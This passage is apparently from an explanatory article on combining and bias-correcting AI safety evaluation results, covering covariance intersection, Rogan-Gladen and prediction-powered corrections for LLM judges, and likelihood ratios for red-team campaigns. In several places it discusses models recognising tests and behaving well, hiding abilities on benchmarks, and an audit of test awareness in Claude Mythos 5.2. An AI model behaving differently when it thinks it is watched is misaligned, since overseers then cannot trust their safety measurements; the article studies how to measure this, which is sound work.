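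The result was so stable because the measurements agreed. Adding an invented measurement of 174.5 GeV moved BLUE's estimate to 172.91 ± 0.29 GeV and shrank its stated error, even though the measurements no longer agreed. Treating the new measurement's systematic error as uncertain moved the combined mass back towards its original value and widened the interval by up to 25%.

Giving less weight to an outlier helps only if the outlier is wrong. If the analyst treats the whole standard error of each instrument in the running example as 50% uncertain, the estimate falls from 4.57% to 4.3%. The red team and the probe lie furthest from the combined value, measured in their own standard errors, so they lose the most influence. If the true rate is 8%, reducing their influence moves the estimate further from the truth, as discarding the red team did.

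The analyst also has to choose ε. Canonero and Cowan suggest reporting results for a range of values when nobody knows enough to pick one. This is good advice for safety evaluations too, since a conclusion that changes when ε goes from 0.2 to 0.5 depends on a guess.

### A guarantee for any correlation

Covariance intersection deals with correlations that nobody knows. Engineers use it in sensor networks, where each sensor shares its estimates with its neighbours and nobody can keep track of how the errors are related. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection*, explain that it gives a combined estimate together with an upper limit on its error that holds for every possible correlation. For a single quantity, the limit on the variance, *B*, follows from

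1/B = ω₁/σ₁² + ω₂/σ₂² + …,

where the σ² are the readings' variances and the analyst chooses the numbers ω, which can't be negative and must sum to 1.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the 1/variance values, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the running example these values are 4 for the benchmark, 1 for the probe and 0.25 for the red team. Putting all the weight on the benchmark therefore gives the smallest limit, and the result is the benchmark's own reading, 4.0 ± 0.5.

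Without any knowledge of the correlations, a tester can't guarantee that any linear combination will improve on the most precise instrument. If the errors all move together, the standard error of a weighted average with positive weights is the weighted average of the standard errors. Weights of 80% on the benchmark and 20% on the probe would then give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the benchmark alone. Negative weights only raise the worst case.

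Covariance intersection is more useful for estimating several quantities at once. If one sensor gives a ship's north-south position precisely and another gives its east-west position precisely, the method can use both. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates* (Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie, 2025) proved that no other linear rule with the same guarantee gives a smaller limit for two unbiased estimates, even if each covers only some of the quantities.

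### Crediting the errors known to be independent

Testers usually know something about the correlations. If they drew the benchmark's prompts and the probe's conversations separately, those sampling errors are independent, whatever the judges have in common. Split covariance intersection uses this knowledge by dividing each variance into a part *P* that may be correlated with the other readings' errors and a part *Q* that is independent of them. For two readings, the limit becomes

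1/B = ω / (P₁ + ωQ₁) + (1 − ω) / (P₂ + (1 − ω)Q₂).

Suppose the benchmark has a sampling error of 0.5 points, the probe has a sampling error of 1.0 point, and each also has a judge-related error of 1.0 point. Nobody knows how strongly the two judge-related errors are correlated.

| Assumption about the errors | Benchmark weight | Estimate (%) | Standard error or its upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
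| All independent | 62% | 4.8 | 0.88 |
| Sampling errors independent, judge errors unknown | 80% | 4.4 | 1.10 |
| Nothing known | 100% | 4.0 | 1.12 |

The split version improves very little on the benchmark alone, because judge-related errors make up most of the total error. If those errors were 0.2 points instead of 1.0, the weights would stay at 80% and 20%, but the limit would be 0.49 points, compared with 0.54 for the benchmark alone. Independent sampling errors therefore help much only if testers also keep the possibly shared errors small, for example by averaging over several judges.

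*Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2023) proves that the split version gives the smallest possible limit for two estimates with errors of this kind. In 2025, Cros and colleagues extended the method to errors with a shared part whose correlation is known, and proved that the extension is also optimal for two estimates. The proofs don't cover three or more estimates, so a tester combining a benchmark, a red team and a probe gets a valid limit, but perhaps not the smallest one.

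All these optimality results assume unbiased inputs, and the limit on the standard error covers only random error. If the true rate in the running example is 8%, the covariance intersection estimate is 4 points too low, even though the limit on its standard error is 0.5 points. The split version's estimate of 4.4% in the table is 3.6 points too low, more than three times its limit of 1.10 points.

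## Correcting bias with a small trusted sample

If the true rate in the running example is 8%, the combined estimates above are several points too low. The tester can't detect this from the readings alone, because they give fewer equations than unknowns. A trusted sample adds an equation. It is a small set of cases labelled by a method accepted as correct, usually careful reading by experts. If a cheap judge labels the same cases, the tester can measure the judge's bias and remove it, which restores the second premise as far as judging is concerned.

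### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. They correspond to the probe's detection rate and to 1 minus its false-alarm rate, so the formula that converted the probe's flags into a rate also corrects a judge's flagged share *a*:

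p = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose the benchmark's judge has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 99%. Correcting the reading of 4.0% for the judge's errors gives (4.0 + 99 − 100) / (50 + 99 − 100), or 6.1%. That means about 92 of the 1,500 responses are harmful. The judge catches 46 of them and wrongly flags 14 harmless ones, for a total of 60, which is the original 4.0%. Judging error therefore explains 2.1 points of the benchmark's bias of −4, and the other 1.9 points have a different cause.

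A judge can also make a model look worse than it is. This judge's missed harms and false alarms cancel when the true rate is about 2%, so it overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same criticism. The model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so its errors cancel when the true rate is near 20%. Raw rates around 20% moved by less than a percentage point. Raw rates of 5% to 8% moved the most, and the formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

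Attack success rates are especially vulnerable to false alarms, because many evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that makes 100 independent attempts, all harmless, will be counted as successful 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. In one comparison, this moved an attack that works by repeated sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses that the judge missed, so it is only half of the Rogan-Gladen correction.

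A reading of zero is the hardest to correct. In the example, the formula would turn it into −2%, which is impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined language-model judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, concludes that a 0% flag rate puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data, which are needed to establish the judge's sensitivity. If a tester knew that the judge caught 20% of failures, zero flags in 1,500 cases would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the sensitivity might be zero, the same result would be compatible with any true rate.

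### Prediction-powered inference

A tester can also correct the average directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the cheap judge's average over a large set and subtract the judge's mean error on the trusted sample:

estimate = (judge's average on *n* cases) − (average of judge's label minus trusted label on *m* cases).

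Suppose experts read another 300 responses, drawn at random from the same population as the benchmark's 1,500. They label 18 harmful (6.0%), and the judge flags 12 (4.0%). The judge's mean error is therefore −2.0 percentage points. Subtracting it from the judge's rate gives a corrected rate of 4.0 + 2.0 = 6.0%, which matches the Rogan-Gladen figure apart from rounding in the counts.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, because the judge's average appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

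variance = Var(judge) / n + Var(judge − truth) / m.

When *n* is much larger than *m*, the last term dominates. It is small when the judge rarely disagrees with the experts. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation under the name "difference estimator".

A poor judge can make this variance larger than that of the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a number λ that controls how much the judge counts:

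estimate = trusted average + λ · (judge's average on *n* cases − judge's average on *m* cases).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. In between, the formula is a weighted average of two unbiased estimates, and the best λ is the weight that BLUE would choose, which is about 0.61 in the example. If the judge had flagged 5.0% of the trusted sample instead of 4.0%, that sample would probably contain more harmful responses than usual, and the formula would lower the experts' 6.0% to 5.4%.

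Both versions require the trusted cases to come from the same population as the rest. They also require a judge that nobody has fitted to those cases, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If a tester rewrites the judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the experts on the 300 trusted responses, the measured error will be too small, and so will the correction.

### What 300 labels buy

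The table compares the methods on the running example, which has 1,500 judge scores, 300 trusted labels and a true rate of 6.1% among the test's responses. Total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Method | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | −2.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Trusted labels alone | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
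| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned λ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction is hardly better than no correction here. The 300 responses include only about 18 harmful ones, which is too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well, and dividing by 0.49 roughly doubles every error. The tester would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge and reporting the experts' count.

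Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The variance of the corrected rate is the sum of three terms, for the sampling error in the flag rate and the uncertainty in the specificity and the sensitivity, divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². Even with unlimited judge scores, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of response can't beat the human labels unless it is right at least 85% of the time. When the true rate is near 6%, it must be right about 95% of the time.

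They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 judge scores and 200 labels, at 21 true rates. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21, while corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the corrected intervals for six models covered the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone, though one was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

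Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that when the trusted sample comes from the same population, prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference has the smallest possible large-sample variance.

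Their test on real data used votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. Two language models served as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, a tenth of the votes served as the trusted sample. All the intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Method | Coverage | Average width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
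| Judge, uncorrected | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not compared |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned λ | Close to 90% | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The uncorrected judge did well only where its two kinds of error happened to cancel. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, its coverage fell to 0%. An interval 0.76 wide is almost useless for a win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. The tuned version's intervals should be compared with those from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, which would be about 0.25 wide by the usual formula. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46 (1 is guessing and 2 is perfect), so they added little or nothing to the votes.

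### Reusing one calibration

Rogan-Gladen can also use a trusted sample from a population with a different harmful share, an advantage these comparisons leave out. Suppose a developer already has expert labels for a collection of transcripts in which half the responses are harmful. If the judge again catches 50% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, Rogan-Gladen still gives 6.1% for the benchmark. But the judge flags only 25.5% of the responses in those transcripts, 24.5 points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would add that difference to the benchmark's flag rate and wrongly estimate 28.5%. Lee and colleagues ran simulations with a true rate of 50% in the test and anywhere from 25% to 75% in the trusted sample, and only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased.

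The advantage depends on the judge making the same mistakes where it is used as where it was calibrated, which may not hold for a new model. Suppose two models both answer 6.1% of requests harmfully, but the newer one words its harmful answers less bluntly, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 50%. The newer model's raw reading is 3.4%, which becomes 4.9% when corrected with the older model's calibration. The newer model would seem safer than the older one and pass the 5% release rule.

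Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger failure in real data. Two judges graded the answers of two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology (points) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
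|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral Large as judge, sharing a calibration more than doubled the error compared with no correction, and the 95% intervals (−49 to −19 and −34 to −12) were entirely below zero even though the true difference was positive. With separate calibrations, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about 100 points wide or more. Tuned prediction-powered inference got the sign right but overstated the lead.

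This happened because both judges were much less accurate when grading Gemma than when grading Qwen. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen with one judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the other. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, each with an interval, before trusting a shared calibration. A shared calibration needs that difference to be small, but a small difference doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, but the shared calibration put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied.

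Checking the difference requires labels for every model, which removes much of the saving. For a release decision, it seems best to use the labels on the model under test and apply tuned prediction-powered inference. An old calibration is more useful as a warning. If the judge's sensitivity has changed between two models, it may change again for the next.

### When the tester knows only bounds

Sometimes a tester knows only roughly how accurate a judge is. If the judge's sensitivity is between 40% and 80% and its specificity is between 98% and 100%, a measured rate of 4.0% is compatible with true rates from 2.6% to 10%. Because that range extends to both sides of 5%, the tester can't tell whether the model meets a 5% limit.

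*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines bounds on error rates with trusted labels. Its method chooses the harmful share, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that together make all the labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within set ranges. These ranges could come from outside knowledge, but in the experiments they came from the trusted sample itself, so the method as tested still needs trusted labels.

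The bounds rule out implausible error rates that a small sample might produce by chance. Using them cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the usual corrections. In estimates of how often Alpaca-7B, an older open model, gave unsafe answers, a version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately cut the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were the fewest labels.

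If the analyst sets wrong bounds on a judge's error rates, or fixes the rates at slightly wrong values, collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias. Shen and colleagues show that when a share *p* of responses is harmful, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate matters (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, or about 15 times as much when *p* is 6.1%. Testers who want to bound a judge's errors should therefore start by having experts read a large number of harmless responses.

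### From a probe's alarms to a rate

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about where the predictions come from, so a probe can replace the judge. The probe in the running example flagged 9.5% of 1,500 conversations. Its developers had measured a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% on their own test data, and adjusting the flagged share for those rates gave the reading of 6.0%.

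Now suppose experts read another 200 conversations from the same traffic and find 16 harmful ones. The probe flags 19 of the 200, of which 10 are harmful. On this traffic, its detection rate is therefore 10/16, or 62.5%, and its false-alarm rate is 9/184, or 4.9%. Rogan-Gladen now gives (9.5 − 4.9) / (62.5 − 4.9), or 8.0%. Prediction-powered inference gives the same figure. The probe flags 9.5% of the sample and the experts 8.0%, so the probe's mean error is +1.5 points, and 9.5 − 1.5 = 8.0.

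The probe's original standard error of 1.0 point was calculated as if the detection and false-alarm rates were known exactly. When the rates are estimated from 200 conversations, the standard error is 3.3 points for Rogan-Gladen and 2.1 for plain prediction-powered inference. The experts' labels alone would give 1.9, and tuned prediction-powered inference gives 1.7. A tester can also use the probe's score directly, without choosing a threshold, which keeps information that a yes-or-no flag discards.

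The corrected readings can go into BLUE as before, with their new standard errors. Suppose each correction uses its own trusted sample, so that the errors are independent, and the red team's reading needs no correction.

| Instrument | Corrected reading (%) | Standard error (points) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6.1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Red team | 8.0 | 2.0 | 18% |
| Probe | 8.0 | 1.7 | 27% |

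The combined estimate rises from 4.57% to 7.0%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Its 95% interval, 5.3% to 8.7%, contains the true value of 8% and is entirely above the release limit. If one trusted sample had been used to correct both the benchmark and the probe, the two corrections would share that sample's random error, and the analyst would have to include their covariance.

### Why the trusted cases need both labels

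The corrections work because the judge and the experts label the same cases. Suppose instead that experts read 300 responses and the judge scores 1,500 different ones. The judge's bias can then be estimated only from the gap between two independent averages. Oberst and colleagues point out that the variance of this gap is the sum of the two averages' variances, so estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the target itself. In this example, the gap has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the experts' estimate. If the judge also scores the experts' 300 responses, random variation in which responses were drawn affects both averages and largely cancels, and the standard error of the estimated bias falls to 1.1.

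Without such pairs, the tester has only rules that, as described earlier, can't beat the unbiased reading at every level of bias. Oberst and colleagues illustrate why with a "biased estimate" that is just an arbitrary constant, such as 5%. The constant carries no information about the model, so a rule that always gained accuracy by using it would do so without any added information. Classical results on estimating a single normal mean show that no such rule exists.

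A rule's performance curve shows the risk of using it. The curve plots the rule's mean squared error, divided by that of the unbiased estimate alone, against the size of the unknown bias. Values below 1 mean that combining helps. The bias at which the curve first rises above 1 is the bias threshold.

If two independent readings are equally precise, and one is unbiased while the other has a bias of μ standard errors, their plain average has a relative error of 0.5 + μ²/4. This rises from 0.5 with no bias to 1 at a bias of 1.4 standard errors and 4.5 at a bias of 4. Oberst and colleagues propose a rule that replaces the unknown squared bias in the formula for the best weight with the squared gap between the readings. Its threshold is about 2 standard errors, and for very large biases its relative error returns to 1 because the rule gives the biased reading almost no weight. Across hundreds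 of simulated settings, it had a higher threshold than every other rule they compared.

The weakness of such a rule is that the gap is noisy. Suppose the red team serves as the unbiased reading and the benchmark is really 4 points too low. A measured gap of 4 points gives the benchmark a weight of 20%, but about one time in six, chance shrinks the gap to 2 points or less and raises the weight to nearly half or more. A tester who can afford expert labels should therefore have the cheap instrument score the same cases.

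### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. Let ρ be the correlation, across responses, between the judge's labels and the trusted ones. Even with unlimited judge scores, no unbiased method that works from these labels alone can do better than multiplying the number of trusted labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

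In the benchmark example, ρ is 0.60, so the multiplier is at most 1.56, and 300 trusted labels can never be worth more than 468 labels, however many judge scores are added. With 1,500 judge scores, they are worth about 428.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is a limit on how many labels a judge can save when it is no better than the model under test. If the judge agrees with the trusted labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself is scored correct, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the labels. In their experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, savings were larger only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit may not apply where judging an answer is far easier than producing one.

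On a safety benchmark, the model's score is its share of safe responses, here 93.9%. A judge that called every response safe would agree with the experts 93.9% of the time without detecting any unsafe responses. The judge in the example agrees with the experts 96% of the time, which is higher than the model's score, but using it still saves less than half the labels. High agreement doesn't guarantee low bias either. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 96% agreement can be off by up to 4 points in either direction, which is most of a 5% release limit.

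An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some it gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as a mistake, so the best model ranks last. Developers who use last year's model to grade this year's face a milder form of this risk.

### Responses the test never produced

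Expert labels can correct errors in how a test's responses were scored, but not bias in the responses themselves. If a model recognises a benchmark prompt as a test and refuses, the experts and the judge will both correctly label the refusal harmless. The trusted sample won't show that the same model would have answered a real user. With 30,000 expert labels instead of 300, the benchmark's corrected rate would be very close to 6.1%, still 1.9 points below the true 8%.

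To correct elicitation as well, the trusted sample has to contain behaviour from the conditions of interest. The sample in the probe example did, because its 200 conversations came from real traffic. An audit of real use measures the target directly, but requests of the relevant kind may be rare. If they make up 0.14% of conversations, like the requests about hate and toxicity mentioned earlier, finding 300 of them means searching about 214,000 conversations. Auditors would need an automatic filter for that, and the audit would omit any requests the filter missed. Reading users' conversations also raises privacy problems, and a new model has no traffic until it is released. A limited release could supply the first sample, provided that the early users resemble the later ones.

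Before release, testers could try much harder to elicit harmful responses on a random subset of the benchmark. They might draw 300 prompts, rewrite each as a realistic request with the context and tools a real user would have, and ask experts to label the new responses. Prediction-powered inference still applies because it needs only a judge label and an expert label for each sampled prompt, and the two labels can come from different responses. Suppose the judge flags 12 of the ordinary responses to these prompts, while the experts find 24 harmful responses under the stronger effort. The correction for both the judge's mistakes and the weak elicitation is then 4.0 percentage points, which raises the benchmark's estimate from 4.0% to 8.0%.

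The ordinary scores help less here, because ordinary responses are worse at predicting behaviour under the full effort. If 8 prompts are on both lists, the correlation is 0.44, and the 1,500 ordinary scores help only about as much as testing 60 more prompts with the full effort. The subset also has to be random, because red-teamers tend to concentrate on prompts that look promising, and a correction measured on those would be too large for the rest.

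No published evaluation appears to have used a trusted sample of this kind, and there is less reason to trust one than to trust an expert's label. How hard testers should push the model depends on what they are estimating. For behaviour in ordinary use, the prompts should be more realistic but not more aggressive. For a capability, testers should push as hard as they can, but the corrected figure is still only a lower limit because someone else might push harder. A model that hides an ability on the benchmark may also hide it on the trusted sample.

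Auditing real use doesn't solve that problem for capabilities. If one user in 100,000 puts in the effort needed to get dangerous help from a model, a random audit of 300 users has a 99.7% chance of missing every such user.

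## Combining bounds and likelihoods, or declining to combine

A tester who has no trusted sample can't measure an instrument's bias, but may be able to set limits on how large it is. If those limits are right, each reading gives a range for the true rate, and the true rate must lie where the ranges overlap.

In the running example, suppose the tester is confident that the benchmark reads at most 5 points too low or 1 point too high, that the probe reads at most 3 points too low or 1 point too high, and that the red team is off by at most 3 points either way. Each range also needs an allowance for random error of 2.39 standard errors on each side. This is more than the usual two because all three ranges have to be right at once, so each may miss only 1.7% of the time.

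| Instrument | Reading (%) | Limits on the bias (points) | Allowance for random error (points) | Range for the true rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.0 | −5 to +1 | 1.2 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Red team | 8.0 | −3 to +3 | 4.8 | 0.2 to 15.8 |
| Probe | 6.0 | −3 to +1 | 2.4 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| Overlap | | | | 2.6 to 10.2 |

The overlap contains the true 8%, but it also spans the 5% release limit, so it doesn't settle the decision. This method gives a wider range, but it lets the tester make much weaker assumptions. The tester doesn't need to know how the errors are correlated, because the chance that at least one range misses can't exceed the sum of the three separate chances. The biases also don't have to cancel. If forty instruments all read 3 points too low, bias limits of ±3 are still correct for every one of them, whereas treating the biases as independent draws put the truth six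 standard errors from the estimate.

If the ranges don't overlap, at least one limit is probably wrong. But an overlap doesn't show that the limits are right. A tester who assumed no bias in any instrument would get an overlap from 3.6% to 5.2%, which excludes the true rate.

Published evaluations often give too little information to set such limits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 post by cheema, discusses the company's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect this awareness has on the model's behaviour. Without that information, the only safe assumption is that the model might have done anything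 in the affected transcripts without test awareness. If 4% of the other 57% contained harmful behaviour, the overall rate without test awareness could be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

### When every instrument reads too low

Suppose the tester can rule out upward bias in every instrument but can't say how large any downward bias might be. Each reading then gives only a lower bound on the true rate, and the tester uses the highest of these bounds. With one instrument, the 95% lower bound is the reading minus 1.64 standard errors. With three, the multiplier rises to 2.13 to keep 95% confidence in the highest bound.

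| Instrument | Reading (%) | Lower bound, uncorrected (%) | Lower bound, corrected for three comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Red team | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Probe | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The tester can claim that the model answers at least 3.9% of the requests harmfully. Because a claim of this kind sets no upper bound, it can show that a model fails a release limit but never that it passes.

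Quoting the highest uncorrected bound, 4.7%, would overstate the evidence. If all three instruments were unbiased and their errors independent, each uncorrected bound would lie above the true rate 5% of the time, but the highest of the three would do so 14% of the time, and the highest of twenty 64% of the time. The correction removes this problem, but each extra instrument lowers all the bounds. With twenty instruments the multiplier is 2.81, and the probe's bound falls to 3.2%. A tester who names the red team as the deciding instrument before seeing any results needs no correction and can claim at least 4.7%.

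Physicists follow a similar convention for limits. The PDG normally quotes the strongest published upper limit on a quantity and almost never averages limits. Choosing the strongest of many limits carries the same risk of selecting one that is strong by chance.

The method fails if even one instrument can overestimate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team program that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that the scorer had counted because they quoted the harmful phrase. According to the paper, such pattern-matching scorers have a detection rate of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of about 30%. If no attack succeeded, 188 attempts scored this way would still show a success rate of about 30%, with a corrected lower bound of 23%. The tester would then have to report "at least 23%" whatever the benchmark and the probe showed.

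If at most one instrument can err upward, the second-highest bound is safe, because at least one trustworthy instrument has a bound at least that high. In the running example, this lowers the claim only from 3.9% to 3.7%. Experts could also read only the 15 attempts that the red team's scorer counted as successes. This removes the false alarms with little work, and any harmful responses the scorer missed can only make the true rate higher. It doesn't correct the overestimate that results if the attacks were more persistent than ordinary users' requests.

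### What a clean test is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. The tester multiplies the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio to get the odds after the test.

Bandana Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for a benchmark on which a model gives no harmful answers. If the elevated harm rate is *p* and the acceptable rate is half of that, the ratio for *n* independent prompts is

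[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench, and an elevated rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77. A tester who began with even odds would still put the chance of elevated risk at 44%. The table converts Kaur's results for other rates into odds and adds the case where the model fails on exactly one of the 520 prompts.

| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
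|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable risk | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable risk |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable risk | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable risk |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable risk | 1.5 to 1 for elevated risk |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable risk | 1.95 to 1 for elevated risk |

A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the elevated rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below. In the first two rows, even a single failure favours acceptable risk, because a model with the elevated rate would usually have failed several times.

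These figures compare two possible results of one benchmark, so they don't show that a clean benchmark outweighs a red team's discovery. Kaur points out that if the question is instead whether the model can produce some dangerous output at all, a clean result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however long the test, because even a capable model would rarely show the ability. A reproduced finding has a ratio of 1 divided by the procedure's false-positive rate, which is 100 if that rate is 1%.

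### Discrimination and attack success

The same calculation works for a red team if we replace *p* and *p*/2 with *q*₁, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A failed attack campaign then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards acceptable risk, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would achieve at an elevated rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns in a row would shift the odds by less than one failure did before. At 90% against both, a failure would mean nothing. An attack success rate reports at most *q*₁, so it can't distinguish these cases. (It is also often hard to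 compare across studies, for the reasons given earlier.)

Estimating *q*₁ requires a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous property. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable.

The running example shows how much depends on these two numbers. The elevated rate is 8% and the acceptable rate is 4%. If the tester assumes that every instrument reads correctly on average, the 60 harmful answers to 1,500 benchmark prompts favour the acceptable rate by more than 300 million to 1. The red team's 15 successes in 188 attempts favour the elevated rate by 21 to 1, and the probe's flags favour it by 1.7 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 10 million to 1 for 4%, although the true rate is 8%. If the tester instead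 knows that the benchmark detects only half of the harm, and so reads 4% for an elevated rate and 2% for an acceptable one, the same 60 answers favour the elevated rate by about 150,000 to 1.

Likelihoods can therefore combine instruments that measure different quantities, which BLUE's simple form can't. But using them requires knowing how each instrument responds under each hypothesis, and a mistake about that produces a wrong answer with far too little uncertainty, as an unrecognised bias does in BLUE.

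### When log-likelihoods add

Multiplying likelihood ratios, or equivalently adding their logarithms, is correct only if the results are independent given the hypothesis. This means that once the tester knows whether the model is safe, one result gives no information about the other. Scores that correlate only because models differ in safety still meet this condition, just as such a correlation doesn't make the errors in BLUE correlated.

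If two independent campaigns like the first of Kaur's hypothetical ones both failed, they would shift the odds by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. Suppose instead that both teams use the same library of attacks, so that after the first campaign has failed, the second fails against half of the unsafe models instead of a tenth, and against 95% of the acceptable ones. The joint probabilities are then 0.1 × 0.5 and 0.9 × 0.95, and the combined factor is only about 17. If the second campaign always failed whenever the first did, the factor would stay at 9.

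The prompts within one benchmark can also violate the condition. Test-makers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one tends to refuse the rest. Kaur's correction is equivalent to applying the earlier formula for the effective number of readings to the prompts from each template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. At an elevated rate of 1%, the odds from a clean result then fall from 13.7 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. When an expert adapts each attack to the previous response, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts.

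Evaluation awareness limits how strongly clean results can favour safety, however many evaluations the tester runs. If there is a 5% chance that an unsafe model would recognise every test and behave well throughout, an unsafe model has at least a 5% chance of producing only clean results. The likelihood ratio from such a run therefore cannot favour safety by more than 20 to 1.

### The W boson and a measurement that did not fit

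Physicists had to decide whether to combine measurements of the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak nuclear force. In 2022 the CDF experiment near Chicago reported a mass of 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV (million electronvolts). This was the most precise measurement at the time, but it was far above both the other experiments' values and the theoretical prediction of about 80,355 MeV.

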